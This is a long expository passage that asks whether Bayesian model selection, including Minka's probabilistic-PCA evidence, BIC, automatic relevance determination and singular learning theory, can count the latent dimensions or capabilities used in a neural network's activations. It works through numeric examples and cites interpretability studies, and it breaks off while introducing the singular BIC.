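# Can Bayesian selection of latent dimensions count the capabilities a neural network's representation uses?

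## What would it mean to count a network's latent capabilities?

Bayesian model selection is a statistical method that compares the probability each model gives to the observed data and chooses the model with the highest. Statisticians use it, among other things, to estimate how many hidden variables lie behind a set of measurements. An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Anyone with access to the network can record these numbers, but finding out what they represent is much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, points out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Before using Bayesian model selection to estimate the number of hidden variables, and perhaps of abilities, behind the recorded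 numbers, we need to specify what we are counting, because "number" can refer here to at least four different quantities.

### Activations, variance and principal components

A layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, for each input or for each token of a text (a word or piece of a word). The length of the list is the layer's width, which is 4,096 at every layer of the three language models examined in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026). A layer's representation is the set of activation vectors it produces over many inputs. Each vector is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the vector, so the representation is a cloud of points.

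The cloud seldom spreads evenly in all directions. Some coordinates rise and fall together, possibly because they share a cause that nobody recorded. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity of this kind. In a latent variable model, a few such variables generate the data by some rule.

Take a layer of width three, and suppose that two independent latent variables, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, drive it. The first two coordinates both equal 1.7 times z₁, the third equals 1.9 times z₂, and each coordinate also has its own random noise with variance 0.2. The covariance matrix of the data holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal. Elsewhere it holds the covariance of each pair, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. To one decimal place:

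| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which the matrix scales without rotating. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along that direction. Here, multiplying (1, 1, 0) by the matrix gives (6, 6, 0), so the eigenvalue is 6. The direction (0, 0, 1) has eigenvalue 3.8, and (1, −1, 0) has 0.2. The eigenvalues add up to 10, the total variance, so the three directions account for 60, 38 and 2 per cent of it. The data have three coordinates but vary mainly in two directions, and the variation in the third is only noise.

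With real data nobody knows how the variables were generated, so someone has to decide how many components to keep. The usual practice, according to Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, is to keep enough to reach a preset share of the variance. They give 70 per cent as a common cut-off and call it subjective. In the example, a cut-off of 70 per cent keeps two directions, 50 per cent keeps one and 99 per cent keeps all three. The participation ratio, which needs no cut-off, divides the square of the summed eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100/50.5, or about 1.98, close to the true number of latent variables, two. But both measures depend on the units. If x₃ were measured in units ten times smaller, its variance would be 380, a single direction would carry 98 per cent of the total, and the participation ratio would fall to nearly one, although the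 data would still come from the same two latent variables.

A component need not be a cause. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate PCA with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, where the first two components account for 78.8 and 16.7 per cent of the variance. They interpret the first as the overall size of a tooth and the second as an aspect of its shape. These interpretations are sensible, but they depend on knowledge of teeth, because PCA supplies only the directions.

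### Four counts for one network

A hypothetical network shows how much the possible counts can differ. Each input contains two clock times and a patch of colour. The network outputs the sum of the times on a twelve-hour dial and the name of the colour, from a list of nine. Its middle layer has width eight.

Suppose that this layer stores the sum as an angle on a circle, and stores it again on a second circle that turns five times as fast. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network, trained on addition that wraps round like a clock, that represents numbers as angles on several circles turning at different speeds. Suppose also that the colour occupies a flat disc, where the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the vividness. Flat arrangements of colour have been found in language models, according to *Sky sphere representation in language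 models* (2026).

The first option is to count directions of variance. Each circle takes up two and the disc takes up two more, so PCA finds six. The other two of the layer's eight dimensions are unused.

A count of local dimensions is lower. From any point in the cloud, only three independent small moves are possible: a change in the sum (which shifts both circles at once), a change in hue, and a change in vividness. This number is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to move about on the surface where the data lie. Schulte and Rügamer use a definition based on how fast the amount of data in a small ball around a point grows with the ball's radius. On a curve the amount grows in proportion to the radius, on a surface in proportion to its square, and the exponent is the dimension. A circle therefore has intrinsic dimension one, although drawing it takes two axes.

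Real activations show the same gap. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied PCA to the language model Llama-3.1-8B's activations on short sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days of the week, taken at the name of the day. The first component followed the clock, and the days formed a ring in the plane of the second and third, so two variables took up three directions. Even the ring's local dimension is doubtful, because times of day, uncertainty between two days and ordinary text all failed to produce activations between neighbouring days. The ring behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous loop, and a set of separate points has no local dimension.

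One could instead count stored features, the properties of the input that a network represents, often as directions in activation space. The invented network has a direction in the colour disc for each of its nine colour names, spaced 40 degrees apart, and it picks the name whose direction fits best. Together with the sum, these make ten features in a layer of width eight. Researchers use the term superposition for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

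This count is the least settled of the four because it depends on what qualifies as one feature. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a feature as a set of values with distances between them, so a whole circle or a whole range of colours can be a single feature. By that definition, the network stores two features, a time and a colour. Barez and colleagues add the condition that a structure in activation space is a feature only if it also causally affects behaviour.

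Finally, one could count the factors that explain a network's behaviour. The invented network adds and names, so most people would say that it has two capabilities, but a statistician would want evidence beyond the designer's description. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a capability as something that can only be inferred from test scores, which are also affected by faulty questions and by answers that a model memorised in training. This inference requires scores from many models. Suppose someone trained a hundred versions of the invented network and gave each a dozen tests. If scores on the adding tests rose and fell together, independently of the naming scores, the analysis would find two capability factors. If the larger versions were simply better at everything, it might find one.

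A factor analysis of test scores uses the same form of equation as a latent-variable model of a layer. Both treat a list of observed numbers as a weighted sum of a few hidden numbers plus error. The lists differ, because each one holds a single network's activations on one input in the layer model, but a whole network's test scores in the factor analysis. A factor found in test scores therefore describes differences between networks, and if it matched a direction inside any one of them, that would be either chance or a new finding.

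### Present in the representation, used for the output

So far, every quantity stored in the invented layer helps to produce an answer. If the layer also recorded the size of the colour patch along a separate direction, and every later layer ignored that direction, three of the counts would go up but the network's capabilities would not change.

| What is counted | Original network | With patch size stored but ignored |
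|---|---|---|
| Directions of variance | 6 | 7 |
| Local dimensions | 3 | 4 |
| Stored features | 10 | 11 |
| Capability factors | 2 | 2 |

Information is present in a representation if one can recover it from the activation vectors. The usual way to test this is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from those vectors. The network uses the information if changing it inside the network changes the output. Trained networks can contain unused information. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model does not need for its task, and *Before the Choice* (2026) takes this result as one of its starting points.

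Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch between what a probe could decode and what affected the answer in a network trained to count the objects in simple images. The network keeps a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total number of objects from a vector belonging to a single object with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from an image with a different total did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the total poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

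Use is also a matter of degree. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a language model that judged statements true or false, and broke its activations into thousands of candidate features. Removing a small set of features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's output changed about 10 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high for the probe alone changed about 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. The features that seemed to matter only to the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers.

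A direction's variance also doesn't show whether the network uses it, because a later layer can multiply a low-variance direction by a large weight and a high-variance one by zero. Two networks could have identical middle-layer activations but different later layers, so that one uses the patch size and the other does not. Any method that takes only those activations as data must return the same count for both networks.

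One mechanism can also serve several abilities. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight to get fourteen and then converting fourteen into February, rather than by turning the circle on which it places the months. Copying the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. The same 28 neurons (single units within a layer) take part in the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Counting by task would give four capabilities here and counting by mechanism perhaps one, and I would not call either count wrong.

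### The proposal

The method under test goes back to Minka's *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*, which chooses the number of dimensions by calculation instead of by a cut-off on the eigenvalues. The paper models each data vector x as x = Hw + m + e, where w is a shorter vector of k latent variables, H is a matrix of weights, m is the mean and e is noise. It then computes the probability of the whole data set for each possible k and picks the k with the highest probability.

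That probability is called the marginal likelihood, or evidence. It is the probability a model gives the data after averaging over all the values its parameters might have taken. It can be used for counting because it does not automatically rise with every added dimension.

Applied to a neural network, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Choose a layer, run many inputs through the network and record the activation vectors.
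2. Fit a latent variable model with one latent variable to those vectors, then one with two, and so on.
3. Compute the evidence for each model and keep the number of latent variables with the highest.
4. Take that number as the number of capabilities that the representation uses.

The mapping from latent variables to activations need not be linear. With Minka's linear equation, the procedure finds directions of variance, while a model that allows curved surfaces comes closer to measuring the local dimension.

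The first three steps are ordinary statistics, with a guarantee that Bayesian model selection finds the true model given enough data, provided that the true model is among the candidates. But activation vectors come from a trained network's arithmetic, and nothing ensures that any of the candidates describes it. The fourth step has no such guarantee. In the invented network, it should give two, but the middle layer varies in six directions and has three local dimensions. Anyone who defends the proposal therefore has to show either that these numbers tend to coincide in real networks or that the number of capabilities can be derived from the number of dimensions.

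## Why does Bayesian evidence penalise an unneeded dimension?

The procedure needs a score that can fall when a model gains a latent variable. The quality of the best fit cannot fall, because a model with two latent variables can match the best model with one by setting the extra weights to zero. Schwarz (1978) started from this problem in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*. Maximum likelihood scores a model by the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, so it always leads to the highest dimension available.

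The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys met the same difficulty in his work on earthquakes. In 1934 he wrote to the statistician Ronald Fisher about fitting a cubic polynomial to the travel times of seismic waves (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021, *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*). The custom was to keep the last term if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and Jeffreys wanted a rule he could justify. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935), he gave half the prior probability to a difference being exactly zero and spread the other half over the values it might otherwise have.

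### Averaging instead of maximising

A Bayesian model has two parts. One gives the probability of the data D for each value of the parameters w. The other is the prior, a probability distribution over w that describes which values are plausible before the data arrive. The marginal likelihood of a model M averages the first over the second:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that could produce many different data sets can give only a little probability to each. Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates this with dice. A five has probability 1/6 on a six-sided die and 1/60 on a sixty-sided one, so rolling a five favours the six-sided die by ten to one, even though either die could have produced it.

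This ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Multiplying it by the two models' prior odds gives their posterior odds.

### One parameter and a hundred observations

Suppose we have 100 independent observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. The simple model, M₀, fixes the mean at zero. The richer model, M₁, gives the mean a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1. Only the sample mean matters for the comparison, because the scatter of the observations around it is equally probable under both models.

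The average of 100 such observations has a standard error of 0.1. M₀ therefore predicts a sample mean drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. M₁ adds the uncertainty about the mean itself, which gives a variance of 1 + 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 1.005. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities at the sample mean that actually occurs:

| Sample mean | Density under M₀ | Density under M₁ | Bayes factor |
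|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.420 | 0.395 | 6.1 to 1 for M₀ |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.380 | 8.6 to 1 for M₁ |

In the first row, M₁ has lower evidence because it spreads its predictions over a range ten times as wide, even though it includes a value, 0.1, that fits the data better than zero does.

The same number comes out if the models predict the observations one at a time. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write the log of the marginal likelihood as a sum of log predictions, which makes the marginal likelihood a product:

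p(D | M) = p(x₁ | M) × p(x₂ | x₁, M) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉, M)

Under M₀ every prediction has variance 1. Under M₁ the first has variance 2, because the mean is still unknown, the second has variance 3/2, the third 4/3, and the hundredth 101/100. The peak height of a normal density is inversely proportional to the square root of its variance. The product 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × 101/100 is 101, whose square root is about 10. The factor of ten against M₁ therefore builds up from its wider predictions, and on a log scale half of it comes from the first nine observations. For the same reason, a model can have low evidence even if it predicts well once it has learned from data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) raises this as an objection to some uses of the method.

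### From the integral to a charge per parameter

Most integrals of this kind have no exact solution. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, a paper that introduced the method to neural-network researchers, starts from the observation that the integrand usually has one sharp peak. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width. Its height is the likelihood at the best-fitting w times the prior density there, and a prior spread evenly over some range has a density of one over the width of that range. Hence:

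evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio of widths is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of avoiding needlessly complex explanations. MacKay interprets it as the fraction of the model's parameter space that remains plausible given the data.

In the example, the posterior width is about 0.1 and the prior width is 1, so the Occam factor is about 0.1. For a sample mean of 0.3, the data are e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times as probable under the best fit of M₁ as under M₀. Multiplying by the Occam factor gives odds of about 9 to 1 for M₁, close to the exact 8.6. For a sample mean of 0.1, the data are only 1.65 times as probable under the best fit of M₁, which is too little to offset the tenfold penalty, so the evidence favours M₀.

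The formula gives no penalty for an extra parameter that the data do not narrow at all, because the posterior is then as wide as the prior and the Occam factor is one. Jeffreys noticed in 1935 that the odds do not change when the prior range is already much narrower than the standard error. A parameter that is merely redundant can therefore go unpenalised.

For k parameters, the Laplace approximation replaces the peak by a k-dimensional Gaussian with the same height and curvature. If ŵ is the most probable parameter value and A is the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior at ŵ, then:

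log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ, M) + log p(ŵ | M) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det A

As a rough guide for familiar problems, Kass and Raftery trust this approximation when there are more than twenty observations per parameter and worry about it when there are fewer than five.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, goes one step further. Each observation adds curvature, so A grows in proportion to the sample size n, and its determinant grows as n to the power k. Dropping every term that does not grow with n leaves:

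log p(D | M) ≈ log of the best-fit likelihood − (k/2) log n

For independent observations and linear models within a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, Schwarz proved that the error in this approximation stays bounded as n grows. In the example, the penalty is ½ log 100, or 2.3, which again reduces the evidence by a factor of ten.

BIC's formula contains no prior, but its approximation to the Bayes factor is more accurate under one prior than under others. Kass and Raftery identify this as a normal prior that carries as much information as a single observation. With unit noise, this prior has a standard deviation of 1, so the example favoured BIC. Under other priors, the error in BIC's approximation may not vanish, however large the sample. Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the ‘Ockham factor’*, splits the log evidence exactly into fit minus a penalty, shows that the penalty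 approaches BIC's in Gaussian linear models, and still advises against using BIC in its place.

A latent variable adds far more than the one parameter of the example, since it needs a weight for every coordinate of the data. In a linear model of a layer of width 4,096, the first latent variable adds 4,096 parameters. With 10,000 activation vectors, BIC subtracts about 18,900 from the log-likelihood for these parameters. An average log-likelihood gain of only 1.9 per vector is enough to offset this penalty.

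### How far the prior decides

Widening the prior in M₁ to a standard deviation of 10, with the same data, lowers the density that M₁ gives to a sample mean of 0.3 from 0.380 to 0.040, slightly below the 0.044 of M₀. The evidence favoured M₁ by 8.6 to 1 under the narrower prior, but now favours the simpler M₀ by 1.1 to 1.

The change barely affects the estimate of the mean, which moves from 0.297 to 0.300. As data accumulate, the prior soon has little effect on estimation, but its width affects model comparison at any sample size. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, does not consider this paradoxical. Someone who is completely undecided about a parameter's value has given almost no probability to any region the data could support, and so has little reason to choose the model that includes that parameter.

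A significance test gives a different result. A sample mean of 0.3 lies three standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about three times in a thousand, so the usual test rejects zero whatever the prior. The disagreement grows with sample size. Robert calculates that with 16,818 observations, a Bayesian who began with even odds would be 95 per cent sure that the mean is zero after a result just significant at the 5 per cent level. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, found no consensus among statisticians on how to resolve the conflict.

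Jeffreys thought the prior range matters little in practice, because it enters only through its logarithm. The example supports him for one parameter. The two models tie at a sample mean of 0.22 when the prior standard deviation is 1, 0.30 when it is 10 and 0.37 when it is 100. A sample mean of 0.1 never favours M₁, whatever the width of a normal prior centred on zero. A sample mean of 0.3 favours it by at most 18 to 1, at a width of about 0.28. The result for 0.3 is less trustworthy because the prior width can change which model it favours, and Kass and Raftery recommend recomputing such a Bayes factor with the prior width halved and doubled.

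But his reassurance does not extend to thousands of parameters. Making the prior ten times wider on each of 4,096 well-determined weights lowers the log evidence by about 9,400, which is half the BIC penalty for that latent variable, so a careless choice of prior width could easily change the count.

Claiming total ignorance doesn't avoid this choice either. An improper prior, such as a constant density c over the whole number line, has infinite total probability, so the value of c is arbitrary. If the mean in M₁ has this prior, the density of the sample mean is exactly c, whatever the data. For a sample mean of 0.3, setting c to 1 favours M₁ by 23 to 1, while setting it to 0.001 favours M₀ by 44 to 1. If both models share the parameter and its prior, c cancels. Minka therefore puts a uniform prior on the mean of the data, which every candidate model has, but a proper prior on the weight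 matrix, whose size depends on the number of latent variables. Some statisticians avoid the problem by using part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper one and computing the Bayes factor on the rest.

### Evidence as the length of a message

The penalty for a parameter can also be measured in bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that any probability distribution over data sets has a matching code, in which the length of each data set's codeword is minus the log of its probability, so more probable data sets get shorter codewords. With logs to base 2, minus the log evidence is therefore the number of bits needed to send the data to someone who knows the model but not its parameters, and the model with the highest evidence compresses the data most. Measurements have to be rounded before they can be sent, but fine rounding adds the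 same number of bits under every model.

In the example, a sender using M₁ could first transmit the mean to a useful precision. Specifying an interval of width 0.1 within a range of width 1 takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the sample mean is 0.3, knowing it shortens the rest of the message by 6.5 bits, for a net saving of 3.2 bits. If the sample mean is 0.1, the rest shortens by only 0.7 bits, so including the extra parameter makes the whole message longer. With a prior of width 10, sending the mean to the same precision takes 6.6 bits, slightly more than the 6.5 it would save at a sample mean of 0.3.

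The message must also specify which model to use. MacKay discusses the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, attributed to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which predicts exactly the data set that occurred. No hypothesis can have higher evidence, but there is one such hypothesis for every possible data set, so each should get a tiny prior probability. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) includes this in the code length by adding minus the log of the model's prior probability, which is the length needed to specify the model. For a short list of candidates with equal prior probabilities, such as one to fifty latent variables, this term is the same for all and can be ignored. MacKay saw no practical advantage in working with code lengths and recommended approximating the evidence directly.

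### When the count converges on the truth

With enough data, the evidence is guaranteed to favour the true model, because the gain in fit and the penalty for the extra parameter grow at different rates. If the true mean is zero, the sample mean stays within a few standard errors of zero however large the number of observations n is, while the factor against M₁ grows as the square root of n. The odds on M₀ therefore rise without limit. If the true mean is 0.01, the log-likelihood gain from M₁ grows in proportion to n, while the penalty on the log scale grows only as log n. M₁ should overtake M₀ at around 117,000 observations, and its lead then grows quickly.

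All this assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Suppose that the travel times in Jeffreys's problem followed a curve that is not a polynomial of any degree. Each further term would improve the fit slightly, and with enough data even a tiny improvement outweighs a penalty that grows only logarithmically, so the chosen degree would keep rising as records accumulated. Similarly, if the noise in a layer's activations is not Gaussian, or the latent variables affect the activations nonlinearly, extra dimensions in a linear Gaussian model can compensate for the mismatch.

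Kass and Raftery point out that the log evidence, as a sum of log predictions, measures how well each model predicted the data, even if none of the models is true. The selected number of latent variables is then the one that best predicted this particular data set, which need not be the number of causes behind it. A simple check is to repeat the selection with ten times as many activation vectors. An unchanged number is some reassurance, but an increase is ambiguous, because weak but real latent variables would also appear only in the larger sample.

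## How does the evidence choose the number of linear dimensions?

The evidence is easiest to compute when the latent variables act linearly and the noise is Gaussian, as probabilistic PCA assumes. Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop popularised this model in 1999, and Minka derived his formula for counting dimensions from it a year later.

### Probabilistic PCA

The model adds two assumptions to the equation x = Hw + m + e from the first section. The k latent variables in w are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the noise e is Gaussian with the same variance v in every direction. The data are then Gaussian with covariance matrix HHᵀ + vI, where I is the identity matrix. If the data have p coordinates and the k columns of H are linearly independent, k eigenvalues of this matrix are greater than v and the other p − k equal v, so counting the latent variables means finding how many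 eigenvalues are greater than v.

In a finite sample the floor is never flat, because chance makes some noise directions look more variable than others. Kazianka and Pilz (2009), in *A Corrected Criterion for Selecting the Optimum Number of Principal Components*, derive the maximum-likelihood fit step by step. Call the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix t₁, t₂, …, tₚ, from largest to smallest. The best-fitting model with k latent variables keeps the k largest as they are and replaces all the others by their average, which becomes the estimate of the noise variance, v̂. For n observations, the log-likelihood of this fit is, up to a constant:

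−(n/2) × [log t₁ + … + log tₖ + (p − k) log v̂]

How much the k-th component improves the fit depends, for given n, p and k, only on the ratio of tₖ to the average of the eigenvalues below it. Drton, McCormack and Windisch (2026), in *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, give the exact expression. If R is the ratio and q = p − k + 1, the gain is:

(n/2) × [q log(1 + (R − 1)/q) − log R]

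The gain is zero when the ratio is one. The three-coordinate layer of the first section had eigenvalues 6, 3.8 and 0.2. Suppose a sample of 100 activation vectors has exactly these eigenvalues. The first component has a ratio of 6 to 2, and adding it raises the log-likelihood by 21.7 nats. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The second component has a ratio of 3.8 to 0.2 and adds another 83 nats.

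Probabilistic PCA can estimate how many latent variables there are and which subspace they span, but it can't identify the individual variables within that subspace, however much data there is. Rotating the variables among themselves, and adjusting H to match, gives the same covariance matrix and so the same probability for every data set.

### Minka's formula, term by term

To turn the fit into evidence, Minka needs a prior on H. He splits H into k perpendicular directions, the variance along each, and a rotation, which drops out because it doesn't affect the fit. Under his prior, every set of k perpendicular directions is equally probable, and the priors on the variances are very broad.

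He then applies the Laplace approximation from the previous section, using the logarithms of the variances as parameters because these can take any value. Choosing k perpendicular directions in p dimensions takes m = pk − k(k + 1)/2 numbers. The result is:

log p(D | k) ≈ −(n/2) Σ log tᵢ − (n(p − k)/2) log v̂ + log p(U) + ((m + k)/2) log 2π − ½ log |A| − (k/2) log n

The sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues. The first two terms measure how well the model fits the data. p(U) is the prior density of the directions. For one direction in three dimensions, it is 1/(4π), one over the surface area of a unit sphere.

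The determinant |A| measures how precisely the data fix the directions. It is a product with one factor for each pair made up of a retained direction i and a direction j further down the list:

n × (1/t̃ⱼ − 1/t̃ᵢ) × (tᵢ − tⱼ)

Here t̃ is the fitted eigenvalue, which equals t for a retained direction and v̂ for the rest. A large gap between two eigenvalues makes the factor large, because the data then distinguish the two directions with little uncertainty. The last term, (k/2) log n, is the corresponding penalty for the k variances.

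For the three-coordinate layer and 100 observations, the formula gives these changes in log evidence, in nats:

| Term | Adding the first component | Adding the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | +21.7 | +83.0 |
| Prior density of the directions | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Powers of 2π | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Precision of the directions | −4.8 | −4.4 |
| Precision of the variances | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Total | +14.8 | +76.3 |

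The terms for the first direction combine into an Occam factor. The posterior covers an area of about 0.053 on a sphere whose area is 12.6, so the data narrow the direction to about 0.4 per cent of its prior range. With the variance term included, the penalty is 6.9 nats, which happens to equal BIC's (3/2) log 100. The formula correctly selects two components. It could not have selected more, because two components and a noise variance can match any covariance matrix of three coordinates.

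The whole calculation needs only the eigenvalues, so once someone has run an ordinary PCA, the evidence for every k costs almost nothing extra.

### Simulated data and photographs of faces

Minka tested the formula on data with a known number of dimensions, in four designs:

| Observations | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | variances 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | variance 1 in 5 directions |
| 10 | variances 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | variance 0.1 in 10 directions |
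| 60 | variances 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | variance 0.25 in 95 directions |
| 100 | four fragments of recorded sound | variance 0.5 in 20 directions |

Minka generated each design 60 times and counted how often each of several methods found the right number of dimensions. In the first design, which had plenty of data, his formula did about as well as cross-validation and a much slower Bayesian method that uses numerical integration. Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. With only ten observations, cross-validation had too little data, and BIC and the slower Bayesian method did poorly because both rely on approximations for large samples. With 95 noise directions, Minka's formula came first and cross-validation second.

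The sound fragments tested the method on signals that are not Gaussian. Minka squared the values in one fragment and cubed those in another to move them further from the model's assumptions. He concluded from the four designs that the method performs very well when the assumed model is correct or partly correct. However, the noise in all four was Gaussian and equal in every direction, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the method performs when the noise breaks that assumption.

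On a database of 301 face images, Minka's formula selected 120 dimensions, far more than people would normally use to extract features. Minka concluded that probabilistic PCA is probably a poor model of how face images arise, and that his method estimates a probability density, which is a different task from finding salient features. A direction adds to the evidence whenever its variance exceeds the noise level by enough to improve the predictions, even if it doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise in a face.

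Kazianka and Pilz later found mistakes in the derivation, including a missing exponential factor and missing corrections for the change to logarithms. Minka had posted a longer version with corrections in September 2008. In Kazianka and Pilz's eight simulated designs, the corrected formula generally recovered the true number of dimensions more often than the original, especially in small samples. In the first design, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which subtracts one nat per parameter from the log likelihood at any sample size, did better than both with fewer than 75 observations, but it stopped improving as the sample grew. On 500 pixels from images of skin lesions, each measured in 270 wavelength bands, the original and corrected formulas both gave seven components, as an earlier analysis had suggested. BIC gave six and AIC eight.

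### Letting the fit switch dimensions off

A search over k requires a separate score for every candidate. In *Bayesian PCA*, Bishop (1998) replaced the search with automatic relevance determination (ARD), which he used to infer the number of dimensions in a single fit.

The fit starts with more columns in H than it is likely to need. Each column has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with its own variance, which is estimated from the data along with the other parameters. If a column explains little beyond noise, its weights are small, so the estimate of its prior variance falls. The narrower prior pulls the weights closer to zero, which lowers the variance estimate again, and this repeats until the column vanishes. A column that explains a lot of variance keeps a broad prior, which barely shrinks its weights. The number of columns left is the estimated number of latent variables.

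Narrowing the prior on an unneeded column raises the evidence, because it removes the Occam factor's penalty for that column's weights. ARD is more convenient than a search, particularly in models that combine several probabilistic PCAs, where trying every combination of dimensions would take too long. It was less accurate in Minka's first design, where it came fifth of seven methods. He thought ARD might predict new data better, since it can partly shrink a doubtful dimension instead of having to keep or discard it.

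### Separate noise for each coordinate

Factor analysis differs from probabilistic PCA only in giving each coordinate its own noise variance. The covariance matrix becomes HHᵀ + D, where D is a diagonal matrix of the p noise variances. Probabilistic PCA is the special case in which these variances are all equal.

The choice between probabilistic PCA and factor analysis can change the count. Take four coordinates that vary independently, with variances 5, 1, 1 and 1. Given enough data, probabilistic PCA finds one component, because it assumes the same noise variance in every coordinate and uses a component for any direction with unusually high variance. Factor analysis finds none, because it allows each coordinate its own noise variance and uses factors only for variation that coordinates share.

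Drton and colleagues point out that rotating the data does not change the number of components in probabilistic PCA, and that rescaling individual coordinates does not change the number of factors in factor analysis. Unlike the participation ratio in the first section, the number of factors therefore does not depend on the units of each coordinate, but it does depend on the choice of axes.

BIC penalizes the p − 1 additional noise variances by ((p − 1)/2) log n. These variances also reduce the number of factors we can count. With six coordinates, a model with three factors and six noise variances can already fit a full-dimensional set of covariance matrices, whereas probabilistic PCA needs five components.

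### A spare component costs half of what BIC charges

BIC and Minka's formula both rely on the Laplace approximation. Drton and colleagues show that this approximation fails when the model has more components than are needed to describe the data, and we have to reject those models to count the dimensions correctly.

This is because weights enter the covariance matrix only through their products. Suppose one column of H is spare, so its true weights are all zero. Raising one of them from 0 to 0.1 changes the variance of its coordinate by only 0.01, while raising a weight from 1 to 1.1 changes the variance by 0.21. With 10,000 observations, we can estimate a variance of 1 to within about 0.014. We would then know a weight near 1 to within about 0.007, but a weight near zero only to within about 0.12.

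At exactly zero, the log-likelihood has no curvature in this direction, so the determinant in the Laplace approximation is zero and the formula fails. The uncertainty about an ordinary weight shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), but for a spare weight it shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4). The penalty for a spare weight is therefore ¼ log n instead of ½ log n. This places it between an ordinary parameter and the completely redundant parameters from the previous section, whose uncertainty the data never reduce and which add no penalty.

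The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a general theory of such models, singular learning theory, which also covers neural networks. In its simplest form, the log evidence for large n is:

log p(D | M) ≈ log of the best-fit likelihood − λ log n

The number λ is the learning coefficient. It equals half the number of parameters when the data can determine every parameter in the ordinary way, which gives BIC, and is smaller when some parameters are redundant. In some models, the formula has a further term in log log n, but Drton and colleagues prove that probabilistic PCA does not need it. For p coordinates, k fitted components and r true ones, with r no larger than k, they find:

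λ = (pk + r(p − k + 1) + 2) / 4

The result holds for any bounded prior density that is smooth and positive everywhere. It assumes a known mean, but an unknown mean only adds p/2 to every coefficient.

For data with 20 coordinates, nine true components and 500 observations, the formula gives the correct model a coefficient of 290/4, or 72.5, which is half the number of parameters, as in BIC. With a tenth component, BIC uses 78, again half the parameter count, but the true coefficient is 301/4, or 75.25. Since the log of 500 is 6.21, the penalty for the tenth component is 5.5 × 6.21, or about 34 nats, in BIC, but only 2.75 × 6.21, or about 17 nats, in the evidence. BIC therefore overstates the odds against this component by a factor of about 26 million.

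Drton and colleagues checked the theory numerically on a model with two coordinates and one component. They computed the evidence at sample sizes from 50 to 500, each time averaging the likelihood over 7,000 random draws from the prior. The evidence should fall relative to the true likelihood by 1 nat per unit of log n if the component is spare and by 1.5 nats if it is real. The fitted slopes were 1.00 and 1.44.

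### A criterion that does not need to know the truth

The new formula is hard to apply directly because λ depends on r, the number we are trying to find. The singular BIC (sBIC), which Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer proposed in 2017, deals with this by averaging over the possible values of r.

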